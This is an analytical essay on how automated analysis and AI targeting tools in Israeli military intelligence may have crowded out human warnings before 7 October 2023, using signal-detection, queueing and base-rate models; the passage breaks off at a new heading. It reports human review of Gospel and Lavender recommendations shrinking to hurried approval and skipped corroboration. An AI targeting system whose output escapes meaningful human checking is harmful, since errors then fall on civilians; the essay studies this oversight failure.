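# How Automated Analysis Can Crowd Out Human Warnings in Military Intelligence

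## How a warning gets from an analyst to a commander

In military intelligence, a warning is a judgement that an adversary may soon act, delivered to someone who can respond. Armies collect more intercepted speech, imagery and online text than their staff can examine, so they use software to filter, translate, score and summarise it. Automated analysis includes all such software, from simple keyword rules to machine learning and language models. Armies commonly keep a "human in the loop", who must review or approve the software's output before anyone acts on it. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the militant group then ruling Gaza, attacked southern Israel and took the country by surprise. Some former Israeli officers have since argued that automated analysis had crowded out human warnings by taking a growing share of attention, staff and credibility, which left less for dangers that people noticed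 on their own.

Ordinary intelligence reporting is meant to inform its readers, whereas a warning is meant to make them consider acting. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, take this distinction from Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence. They take a stricter condition from Cynthia Grabo, a warning specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency: "Warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has received one. Warning therefore depends heavily on escalation, which here means passing a warning up to a more senior person, inside or outside the normal chain of command, not widening a conflict.

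### Who does what in Israeli military intelligence

Aman, the Military Intelligence Directorate of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), has broader responsibilities than most military intelligence services. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) describes it as Israel's "national estimator," with the country's largest strategic analysis unit and responsibility for leading the yearly discussion of intelligence estimates with the government. Israel has no equivalent of the American Director of National Intelligence to integrate its agencies' work. Aman and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, share responsibility for analysis on Gaza.

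Inside Aman, Unit 8200 collects and processes intercepted communications, and the Research Division turns that and other material into assessments. The head of the Research Division serves both the government and the army. He reports to the prime minister, the defence minister and the cabinet, and according to War on the Rocks he can do so without prior approval from his military superiors. In practice he may have less freedom. Hanauer and Connell recount that Brigadier General Amit Saar, who held the post in 2023, had clearance from the chief of staff and Aman's director to send the prime minister an emergency letter, but the attack came first. They read his need for clearance as a sign that officers feared looking insubordinate or alarmist.

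The Gaza Division, which guards the border with the Strip, has its own intelligence staff, who follow Hamas for the division's commander. The division is under Southern Command, which has its own intelligence officer. Responsibility for warning overlapped between these bodies. According to the inquiry findings listed by Israel National News, investigators faulted the Intelligence Directorate and Southern Command for giving no early warning, and the Gaza Division for failing to recognise the growing threat.

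### One conversation, seven steps

Suppose two men in Gaza talk on the phone about a delivery of watermelons. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, according to a source in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. The call has to get through seven steps to become a warning.

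The first stage is collection. Somebody must have decided to listen to the line in question, and if a manager has moved the listeners elsewhere, the warning never arises. Roll relates that in May 2023 Southern Command's intelligence officer complained that Unit 8200 was directing too little collection at Gaza. The adversary can also stop a warning at this stage. Hanauer and Connell note that Hamas's planners passed orders in person, by courier and over hard-wired telephone lines.

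At the filtering step, the recording competes with everything else that came in that day. Traditionally, analysts set their own search terms and chose what to read. In *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a committee of the US National Academies outlined a possible successor, a recommender system that learns from analysts' searches and ratings which material to show them. Under either method, a call that matches nothing stays unread. Loosening the filter would give analysts more irrelevant material. Dwoskin's source asked whether anyone picking up a thousand conversations a day would want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza.

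Next, a linguist or software translates the material. A translation can be correct word for word and still lose the message, for example if it takes "watermelon" to mean the literal fruit. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, Kuperwasser (2007) drew on his years as a senior Aman officer to argue that processing raw material is already analysis, because the collectors' choices at this stage affect what analysts can conclude. He considered the divide between collectors and analysts one of the most marked in Israeli intelligence. Starting in the late 1990s, Aman's reforms tried to close it by giving one officer for each arena authority over both groups.

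Then an analyst has to decide what the call means. Hanauer and Connell give the example of one report that Hamas fighters are drilling at the fence and another that they are short of ammunition. The first suggests that Israel should act and the second that it need not, yet both may be true. An analyst who judges the call routine can stop the warning here, and can usually find a reason to do so in the prevailing view of the enemy.

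A worried analyst writes a report. A superior may soften it or hold it back, and the distribution list determines who can read it. Wording also matters. American agencies tie phrases such as "very likely" to a probability of roughly 80 per cent. According to Hanauer and Connell, Israeli analysts and border sentries had no common scale. Some passed on bare observations and others predicted an invasion, which made individual reports easy to dismiss. A finished report can also fail to reach the people who most need it. Unit 8200 obtained Jericho Wall, the Israeli name for Hamas's plan for a mass ground attack, and Aman turned it into a report in 2022. Yet nobody briefed Major General Shlomi Binder on it while he headed the IDF's Operations Division, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

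The sixth step is briefing, where senior commanders depend on their staffs to select what they see. Staffs usually pass over a warning about next year in favor of today's crisis. Selection can also fail when the threat is imminent. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that some officers received only fragments of the warning signs that night, alongside reassuring signs.

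The last step is the commander's decision. The commander may disbelieve the warning, delay acting on it, or give an order that nobody carries out. Ynetnews reported that in July 2022 Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for war on the basis of Jericho Wall, and that no action followed. Binder later held the same post and heard nothing of the plan while in it. The two accounts suggest that a warning can reach the right office and still lapse when a new officer takes over.

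The stage at which a warning is lost matters for automation. Information can be lost in collection, filtering or translation without anyone knowing, but from the analysis step onwards at least one person has the warning and can try another way to pass it up the chain.

### Misses and false alarms

An analyst with the watermelon call in hand can be wrong in two ways. A miss is silence before an attack that comes. A false alarm is an alert about an attack that does not. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applied to intelligence a theory that grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar. Evidence comes in degrees, but an alert is a yes or a no, so the analyst needs a threshold of evidence above which to speak. Two rates then describe the results: the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that draw an alert, and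 the false alarm rate, which is the share of quiet periods that draw one. The analyst's skill is the distance between them,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates and leaves d′ alone.

Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. An analyst with a d′ of 1.5 who speaks up readily might catch 84 per cent of real threats and raise false alarms in 31 per cent of quiet weeks. With a stricter threshold, the same analyst could cut false alarms to 7 per cent, but misses would rise from 16 per cent to 50. The analyst's ability to tell real threats from quiet weeks would be the same in both cases.

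Where the threshold settles depends on what each error costs the person who makes it. Let p be the probability of an attack as the analyst sees it, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Silence costs pM on average and an alert costs (1 − p)F, so speaking up is the cheaper course only when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing an attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify an alert. But if the service punishes analysts equally for both errors, an analyst will wait until the chance reaches 50 per cent, even though a surprise attack would harm the country just as much.

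The pressure is worse because attacks are rare. If one week in a hundred precedes an attack, only about one in 37 alerts from the analyst who warns more readily will be right, and colleagues will say that he cries wolf. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call what tends to follow "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold for warning. The resulting false alarms damage its reputation, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Only an improvement in d′, the ability to distinguish real threats from false ones, would reduce both kinds of error.

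McClelland cites laboratory experiments in which people moved their thresholds when the consequences of error changed, but he presents it as reasonable speculation, with examples, that whole services do so too. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to treat an Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The shift can go either way. McClelland thinks American counter-terrorism analysts learned to warn too often because their critics punished misses. More misses are likely in services, or parts of services, where false alarms hurt careers more than misses do.

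### Checking and warning

The person in the loop has two jobs: to check the machine's output and approve or reject it, and to warn of dangers that the output does not include.

Most rules and most public debate about automated analysis concern checking output that somebody can inspect. An Israeli intelligence official told Dwoskin that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. Before a proposed target entered the army's target bank, analysts had to confirm it from at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at The Hague has raised the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb.

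There are fewer procedures for warning about something an automated system missed than for checking what it flagged. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, has a devil's advocate office that argues against prevailing assessments, but no sign-off rule can make an analyst notice an intercepted call that a filter passed over. When the system flags an item, someone has to deal with it, but nothing similar prompts an analyst to search the unflagged material. The analyst must find time to look, and must then persuade a superior who sees nothing of the kind in the system's output. The superior may take the lack of an alert as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants).

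Most of the work that the National Academies committee foresaw for analysts also consists of responding to the system. The analyst would rate the information the system recommends, rate hypotheses, and review a draft report the system has written. The committee did leave room for analysts to run their own searches, and it wanted the system to flag information that fits no existing model. The chapters that follow are mainly about warning, and discuss checking the system's output only where it takes time or attention away from warning.

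### The claim about 7 October

The problem came to public notice in December 2024, when two unnamed former senior Israeli commanders told the Washington Post that an intense focus on AI was a significant reason why Hamas's October 2023 attack caught Israel off guard. In the version of the article published by the NZ Herald, they said the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders. They said technological findings received too much weight and analysts struggled to get their own concerns to senior officers. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 and championed the change, declined to comment. In the article, the IDF defends its use of AI in bombing but does not address this charge.

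The claim is disputed, mostly by people who offer other explanations rather than deny it directly. The IDF's own review, whose findings were published in February 2025, mainly blamed a mistaken belief. Roll reports that Aman's officers thought Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet, so they misread the signs of preparation. DW reported that a military official told journalists, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." A summary by the Center for Israel Education lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the review's findings, but that phrase may refer to cameras and sensors as much as to software that analyses intelligence.

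Hanauer and Connell also blame leaders who would not listen. They write that Israeli policymakers and commanders rarely received the analysts' warnings about Hamas, and refused to believe those they did receive. A fixed idea about Hamas is enough to explain the disbelief, but it explains less well why so few warnings arrived. The former officers' claim is most plausible as an explanation for that shortage.

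## When machines produce more than people can review

An army that keeps a human in the loop can act on machine output only as fast as people can check it. Yossi Sariel argued for removing this limit, the human bottleneck, before he took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. His book *The Human-Machine Team*, published under the pen name Y.S (2021), resulted from a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington. It sets out what he hoped to gain from the changes he later made as commander.

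### Sariel's case for speed

Sariel's main example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, rather than Hamas. In the 2006 war, Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel in 33 days. Sariel estimated that it had over 100,000 by the time he wrote, many of them in towns and villages. To stop the fire, Israel would have to find the launchers, and to avoid killing civilians, it would also have to know whether fighters were manning a launcher at a given moment and who else was nearby. Sariel called a target that comes with this knowledge a "target in context". He asked his readers to imagine having 80,000 of them ready before a war and 1,500 new ones on every day of fighting.

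He argued that people could not do this by hand. Preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators years of work, and within a few weeks or months nobody could say which of the early ones were still relevant. Once a war began, no number of extra staff would produce enough new targets each day. He saw people as a bottleneck both in locating targets and in deciding whether to approve them.

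He proposed a "targets machine". Engineers would train a model on sites that analysts already knew, then use it to search for others. A few clues would be strong, such as a classified report that links information to a location. Hundreds more would be weak on their own, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member or getting a new phone every few months. Investigators and the machine would reach what he called mutual decisions, and the team could "blast the bottleneck wide open".

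The argument has force for a small country facing that many rockets. If its analysts can confirm only a few hundred launchers, the rest keep firing. Sariel also expected a faster process to shorten wars, because an enemy whose position worsens every day will want to stop fighting. He thought it would spare civilians too, since commanders would know when no civilians were near a launcher.

### What he thought machines could not do

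One former officer called Sariel's unit an "AI factory", but Sariel was more cautious in his book than that label suggests. He wrote that a machine does not understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot think "out of the box". It can beat any chess player but could not have invented chess. It might set out the options in a choice between war and peace, but people would still have to choose. He also wrote that he did not expect machines to understand complex situations that had never occurred before.

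He also saw that war is hard for a machine to learn because machine learning needs thousands of examples, whereas each war happens once and the enemy tries to mislead observers. He argued that the data are not unique even if the war is, so engineers should build their models from the data and not from the features of earlier wars.

That reply is more convincing for finding targets than for warning of attacks. Hidden launchers resemble one another, so a model can learn from the known sites, but it would have almost nothing to learn from for a mass ground attack of a kind that Hamas had never carried out. By Sariel's own account, a person would have to recognise that danger.

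Sariel wanted machines to help with warning. He proposed a "smart border", where software would combine cameras, drones and phone data to pick out unusual activity, and a group of analysts would deal with the results. He also described a system for stopping attackers who act alone. Staff listed the traits of past attackers, the machine produced a list of suspects, and people checked it and decided what to do. He claimed that this method prevented tens of attacks every month. An outsider can hardly test that claim, because some of the people stopped might never have attacked anyone.

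Sariel described the partnership he wanted as *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying in pairs. In a story from the Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan loses his study partner, who used to answer each new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. The replacement offers 24 reasons why the rabbi is right, and the rabbi despairs. A reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes would be like the replacement. Reviewers need time to think of objections if they are to act like the original partner.

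The book says that, when testing a targets machine, a match of 70 or 80 per cent is usually good enough. If that means 20 to 30 per cent of the machine's suggestions are wrong, 1,500 new targets a day would include 300 to 450 bad ones, which reviewers would have to find. Faster searching therefore creates more work for the people who approve targets.

Language work followed the same pattern. According to the NZ Herald, Sariel concluded that technology could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language analysts within five years. His own wording was milder, saying that machines could take over more than 80 per cent of linguists' tasks in that time but armies would still need linguists, although he expected the job to have almost disappeared by 2040. By April 2022, Israeli military intelligence was starting to give up some of its translators and was using other staff to train the software. Siman-Tov,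 a reserve lieutenant colonel and intelligence researcher, reported this in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (2022), an article for The National Interest. Analysts could now read raw material without depending on the collection units or waiting for a translator, but they also had more to read.

### Review under load

In 2023 Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as the army's chief of staff, gave the best-known production figures for the Gospel, software that searches intercepts, satellite images and social media and recommends places to strike. He said that analysts could produce 50 new targets in Gaza in a year before the Gospel, and that it generated 100 a day once it was running.

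Taken at face value, that is a 730-fold increase, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The first refers to targets analysts had prepared for the army's target bank, while the second may include suggestions that still had to pass review. Kohavi was also an enthusiast, and he had appointed Sariel. A Unit 8200 commander gave a lower rate in a talk that the NZ Herald also cites. He said the army had used data science to hit 450 targets in its 11-day war with Hamas in 2021, or about 41 a day. Even at that rate, the army would use up the old yearly output in little more than a day.

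The review load was heaviest after 7 October 2023, when the army used up the targets it had already prepared and turned to the Gospel for more. Its targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and from Lavender, a program that scores Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Vetting one recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, but that range does not show how many were vetted in only a few minutes.

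The army also required less evidence. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. That source accepted halving the checks, "because it's war", but objected that staff sometimes skipped them entirely.

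Staff sped up other checks by using a rough proxy instead. One soldier's unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed green and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The soldier thought calling people to ask whether they were at home would have been more accurate, but it would have taken far longer.

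The IDF replied by pointing to its rule that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and an intelligence official said the tools do not make decisions autonomously. In a statement to the Post, the army said that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate, and that its tools had reduced collateral damage. These statements are compatible with the soldiers' accounts of hurried vetting. Requiring an officer's approval does not determine how long the officer spends on a target or how much evidence the officer sees.

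Some early reports went further and said that people reviewing Lavender's suggestions had only seconds to decide. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of automation bias among American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say this is probably wrong. They cite the Post's investigation and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This explanation is useful because it puts responsibility on the people who set the rules, but it does not make the review more thorough. The same investigation contains the accounts of soldiers who skipped corroboration altogether.

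An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, argues that people reviewing machine-generated targets can check whether the targets look roughly as expected and catch obvious errors, but cannot verify the reasoning behind them. Redoing the analysis would defeat much of the purpose of having the machine, and nobody could do it at the speed of the operation. Under pressure, such review turns into approval. The piece compares it to a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding them. The author wants machines to act alone in some cyber operations and so has a stake in showing that human review achieves little. But the author also grants that reviewers sometimes catch real mistakes, and proposes slowing a system down or narrowing its job where human review should count.

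The United States has also used software to do more targeting with fewer people. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2024 study by Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period. This account is also second-hand and rests on a 2026 report by Manson.

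Maven reduces the number of analysts and support staff needed. The number of senior commanders has not increased, and each may have more to decide. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might notice something the software has missed, though the staffing figures cannot show how much that matters.

### Why delays grow suddenly

A staff can cope for months and then fall badly behind after a small rise in work. The simplest model of a queue explains why. Suppose that items reach a reviewer at an average rate of a per hour, and that the reviewer can handle m per hour. As long as a is smaller than m, the mean time an item spends in the system, including the review itself, is

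W = 1 / (m − a).

The delay depends on the gap between how fast items arrive and how fast they can be reviewed. If a reviewer can handle 10 items an hour and 8 arrive, each item spends an average of half an hour in the system. At 9.5 arrivals an hour it spends 2 hours, and at 9.9 it spends 10. The delay has grown twentyfold although the workload has risen by less than a quarter. If arrivals reach 10 an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

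Reviewers need spare time to keep delays short because items arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is free for a fifth of the day can clear a sudden batch in the next quiet spell, but one who is free for 1 per cent of the day is still working through it when the next batch comes. An efficiency drive that fills every idle minute therefore makes delays longer.

A staff that is falling behind can accept fewer items, find more reviewers or do less work on each item. The last is the quickest to arrange. With 9.5 items arriving each hour, halving the work on each would let the reviewer handle 20 an hour instead of 10. An item would then spend less than 6 minutes in the system instead of 2 hours. The reported cut in corroboration for Lavender was a step of this kind. It clears the backlog but causes errors that show up later.

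### When the commander becomes the bottleneck

Sariel wanted to stop human slowness from holding back the machine. If he succeeded, the bottleneck would move up the chain of command. An army can buy more servers and train more analysts, but a division has only one commander, with the same number of hours in the day as before. Once machine output fills those hours, everyone below competes for the commander's attention, and a worried analyst's warning is just one of many items to review.

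Commanders probably have more reason to review machine-generated items first. A recommended target comes with coordinates and goes out of date quickly. It may also have a regular place on the agenda. The NZ Herald describes daily intelligence reports in which senior commanders reviewed potential targets. An analyst's worry about what Hamas intends has no coordinates and usually no date, so a staff officer can put it off without missing a deadline.

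A second queue, with invented numbers, gives an idea of the harm this does. A commander can handle 10 items an hour. Machines send 9 items an hour and people send one warning every two hours on average, so the commander is busy 95 per cent of the time. After each item, the staff hand over the next one according to a fixed order of priority.

Let R be the average amount of work left on the item in hand when a new one arrives. In this model R is the total arrival rate divided by m², which gives 9.5/100, or 0.095 hours. Let u₁ be the share of the commander's time that the favoured type of item takes up, and u the share that both types take up together. The mean wait before the commander turns to an item is then

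R / (1 − u₁) for the favoured type, and

R / [(1 − u₁)(1 − u)] for the other.

When staff review machine items first, u₁ is 0.9 and u is 0.95. A machine item waits 0.095/0.1 hours, or 57 minutes. A warning waits 0.095/(0.1 × 0.05) hours, or 19 hours, because it waits for the machine items already in the queue and for those that arrive in the meantime, at nine an hour. If the staff reverse the order, u₁ falls to 0.05 and the waits are very different.

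| Order of handling | Mean wait for a human warning | Mean wait for a machine item |
|---|---|---|
| Machine items first | 19 hours | 57 minutes |
| In order of arrival | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| Human warnings first | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

Warnings make up about one item in twenty, so reviewing them first barely delays the rest. If reviewers leave them until last, nine or ten warnings are waiting at any time.

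A small increase in machine output makes warnings wait much longer for review. If machine items rise from 9 an hour to 9.3 and are still reviewed first, their wait grows from 57 minutes to 84, while a warning's wait grows from 19 hours to 70. An officer who tracked only the machine items would think the system was keeping up.

In the model, putting warnings first is worthwhile if delaying a warning by an hour does more harm than delaying a machine item by an hour. Switching from machine items first to warnings first shortens the wait for each warning by 18.9 hours and lengthens the wait for each machine item by 1.05 hours. With an average of half a warning and nine machine items per hour of operation, the time saved and the time added are both 9.45 hours, so the total delay stays the same.

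Most warnings are false alarms, which weakens the case for giving them priority. Suppose only one in 37 is right, as in the earlier example of the analyst who warns readily, and delaying the other 36 does no harm. To justify priority, an hour's delay to the true warning must do at least 37 times as much damage as an hour's delay to an average machine item. That is easy to believe for a warning of a mass attack within days, but less obvious for a warning about next year. Proposals to reserve some of a commander's time for human warnings rest on the same comparison.

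This evidence does not prove that Aman's commanders were overloaded before 7 October. The vetting times and the cut in corroboration date from the war that followed, when finding targets was urgent. For the period before the attack, the evidence of crowding out comes mainly from the former officers' testimony. Their account fits the model, but it would also fit if commanders had enough time and did not want to listen.

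### Where real staffs differ from the model

The formulas hold for a single commander who works without a break and never drops an item halfway through. Items arrive at random and independently of one another, and handling times vary at random, averaging six minutes for both types. Nobody withdraws a warning, and the rates stay constant long enough for the averages to settle.

Some of these assumptions make the delays look too short. The 19 hours are working hours, so for a commander with an eight-hour day they come to more than two days. Alerts and warnings also tend to arrive in clusters. An enemy preparing to attack may set off many machine alerts just as several analysts become worried, so their warnings join the queue when it is longest. The number of alerts depends partly on where engineers set the software's threshold.

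Warnings may also take longer to handle. A commander can approve or reject a familiar kind of target quickly, but may need half an hour to discuss an argument about enemy intentions. If machine items still took up 90 per cent of the commander's time, the remaining 10 per cent would allow one such discussion every five hours. Two or three warnings would arrive in that period, so on average three in five would never be heard.

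Other features of real staffs shorten the wait. Commanders have deputies who can share the load, although each deputy is another person who may set a warning aside. An alarmed officer can interrupt by telephone or walk into the room, which the model does not allow. Unit 8200's custom of letting junior analysts brief senior commanders served a similar purpose. Warnings can also leave the queue unread because they go out of date, and some analysts give up and stop sending them. A staff that measured only the warnings it had handled would find a short average wait, even though many others had received no answer.

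A defender of automation could object that the model leaves out automation's main benefit, which is that better software helps commanders handle items faster as well as produces more of them. Suppose that a clearer display cut the time for a machine item from six minutes to 36 seconds, and that machine output rose tenfold to 90 items an hour. The commander would be as busy as before. Warnings would still come last and take six minutes each, but they would wait about 2.8 hours instead of 19, because a single machine item would rarely occupy the commander for long. Software that merged duplicate reports or discarded weak ones before they reached the commander would cut the wait further.

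The objection is sound if a reviewer can properly judge a machine-generated item in 36 seconds. That may be long enough for a routine alert, but a reviewer assessing a proposed strike on a house would hardly have time to read the evidence, let alone think of why the machine might be wrong.

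## What automated filters and unlabelled reports hide

A commander who spends only 36 seconds on an item at least sees it, but staff read mainly the raw intelligence that software ranks as worth reading and may never see the rest.

### From raw traffic to a ranked list

A filter first describes each message, phone or person with a set of measurements called features, such as how many towns a phone's owner visits in a month. It combines these into a score that estimates how closely the case resembles what analysts are looking for. Engineers set a threshold, and the software raises an alert for every case that scores above it. Staff review the alerts from the highest score down. If they have time for only 500, they don't read the 501st, even though it passed the threshold.

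In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing a filter of this kind to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Its slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a program that scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan on up to 80 features of travel and phone use. The team knew of only seven couriers. It held back each one in turn, trained the program on the other six and a random sample of phones, and checked whether the program could find the missing courier.

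When the team ran an improved version on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were phones that the NSA was already targeting. Chance would have produced fewer than one. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track, but the test was partly circular because the team had taken extra training examples from the agency's own reports about couriers, keeping the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A journalist who travels to meet militants can look much like a courier in phone records.

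*From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, an IDF paper by three officers that the Associated Press dates to 2021, describes the approach of Unit 8200 and its Data Analytics Center, whose staff are the first to handle raw material. Under the older method, a specialist wrote rules for retrieving, say, everything connected with a terrorist cell, and had to write new rules for each problem and keep them up to date. Under the newer method, an analyst gives the software examples of known cell members, and it returns other people who behaved similarly. The analyst marks the good and bad suggestions, which improves the next list.

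This kind of learning needs examples that people have labelled. The officers say the center's staff spent thousands of hours on labelling, which became part of the daily job because the data kept changing. They sorted dozens of requested uses into seven types and set out to build a general tool for each type. They also created a post for someone familiar with the intelligence work, who would define each problem, choose the measures of success and study the errors.

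The officers expected the results to be more precise than most experts' manual work, but they gave no error rates, so an outsider cannot check this. They did acknowledge that published algorithms rarely worked on real problems without changes, and that the center risked losing some of its language skills and its understanding of the enemy.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service intercepts a million messages a day and 10 of them are significant. A filter catches 99 per cent of the significant ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real.

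The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how well a test detects it. Let p be the share of messages that are significant, T the share of those that the filter catches, and F the share of the other messages that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alert is real is then

pT / [pT + (1 − p)F].

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show why overall accuracy is a poor guide when events are rare. A program that never raised an alert would classify about 99.999 per cent of the million messages correctly but would detect none of the rare events.

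Engineers can make the filter stricter by raising the threshold. In the table, the strict filter uses the same scores as the lenient one.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Significant messages caught | 99% (9.9 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Other messages flagged by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 0.8% |

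The strict filter saves staff from reading 9,000 alerts a day but loses two of the ten significant messages. At three minutes an alert, the lenient list takes 500 hours to read and the strict one 50. Ten people working eight hours each could finish the strict list and see all eight of its significant messages. They could read only 1,600 alerts on the lenient list and, if the list was in random order, would find one or two significant messages. A small staff can therefore find more significant messages with the strict filter, even though it loses some.

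Catching more of the significant messages does little to make alerts more reliable. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) considers a search for artificial signals from space in which, again, only 10 in a million are real. A detector that was wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time would catch nearly all ten, yet about 99 per cent of its detections would be false because it would also be checking so many ordinary signals.

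The invented error rates are realistic for software that looks for intruders in network traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and that only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. The NSA's courier program had lower false alarm rates in its tests. Its first successful version flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones, and the improved version 0.008 per cent, but both missed half the couriers. Across 55 million phones, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alerts. The program may perform worse in practice than in these tests. According to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, one critic thought the algorithm was good but the training data unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

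Buyers of such software may not learn how many of its alerts will be wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines tools that American courts use to flag defendants as likely to commit violence. The main validation studies usually report how well a tool ranks people overall, but rarely report what share of its flags are correct at the threshold in use. An army that bought a filter based on a claim of "99 per cent accuracy" would likewise not know how many of its alerts would be wrong.

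*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches quickly removes innocent people from the alerts, but beyond a certain point it also removes many real targets. The share of correct alerts then rises more slowly or levels off.

Filters are still useful. Only one message in 100,000 is significant, but even with the lenient filter, about one alert in 1,000 is. If a second filter with the same error rates checked the 10,000 alerts, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 110 alerts would remain, and 9 per cent of them would be significant.

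It is hard to make the two filters independent when both rely on the same words. Whether misses are independent also affects how much harm they do. If a filter catches 80 per cent of significant messages and its misses are independent, it will almost never miss all ten messages about one plan. But if the plotters use the same unfamiliar code word in every message, the filter may well miss all ten.

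### Watermelons and slang

A source told the Washington Post that Hamas used *batikh* (watermelon) to mean a bomb, and that the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. Suppose 1,000 calls mention watermelons and five of them are about bombs. Flagging every call gives analysts 995 useless alerts, while ignoring the word misses all five.

Better translation would not solve this, because the useful evidence is who is calling, whether the quantity makes sense, and what the two men do afterwards. An analyst who has listened to one of them for years may know that he has never sold fruit. Software can use facts like these too, if someone has included them as features and it has enough confirmed examples to learn from. The 8200 officers wrote in their paper that even a perfect transcript leaves out intonation and cultural and religious meaning that a person in the room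 would understand.

Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found some Arabic-language systems inaccurate because they did not recognise key slang words and phrases. The NZ Herald reports that an audit, possibly the same one, found one language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. The article gives no date or error counts, so it does not show how many messages the software misread, or whether any concerned Hamas's plans.

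Other evidence makes the finding plausible. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports a 2024 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that existing language models could process only standard Arabic, the language of formal writing and the media, and not spoken dialects. One of the magazine's sources explained that there were too few transcripts of everyday Arabic conversation online to train a large model. In the second half of 2024, Unit 8200 was still training its own, partly on intercepted conversations. It already had smaller models that transcribed spoken Arabic and translated it into Hebrew.

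Translation errors can also create unfounded suspicion. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cites an intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic. In one example he gave the Associated Press, the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher was the same as the word for "payment". The software chose the wrong meaning, which could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. The army requires an Arabic speaker to check such translations, but the checker missed the error at first, and the officer noticed it because he happened to be there.

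He also described a spreadsheet titled "finals" that the system had attached to several people's profiles as evidence against them. It was a list of at least 1,000 high school students due to sit an exam. He caught that mistake too. In both cases a person could catch the error because the software had flagged something, but nobody reviews a coded call that the software classifies as a chat about fruit.

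### New plans and deliberate deception

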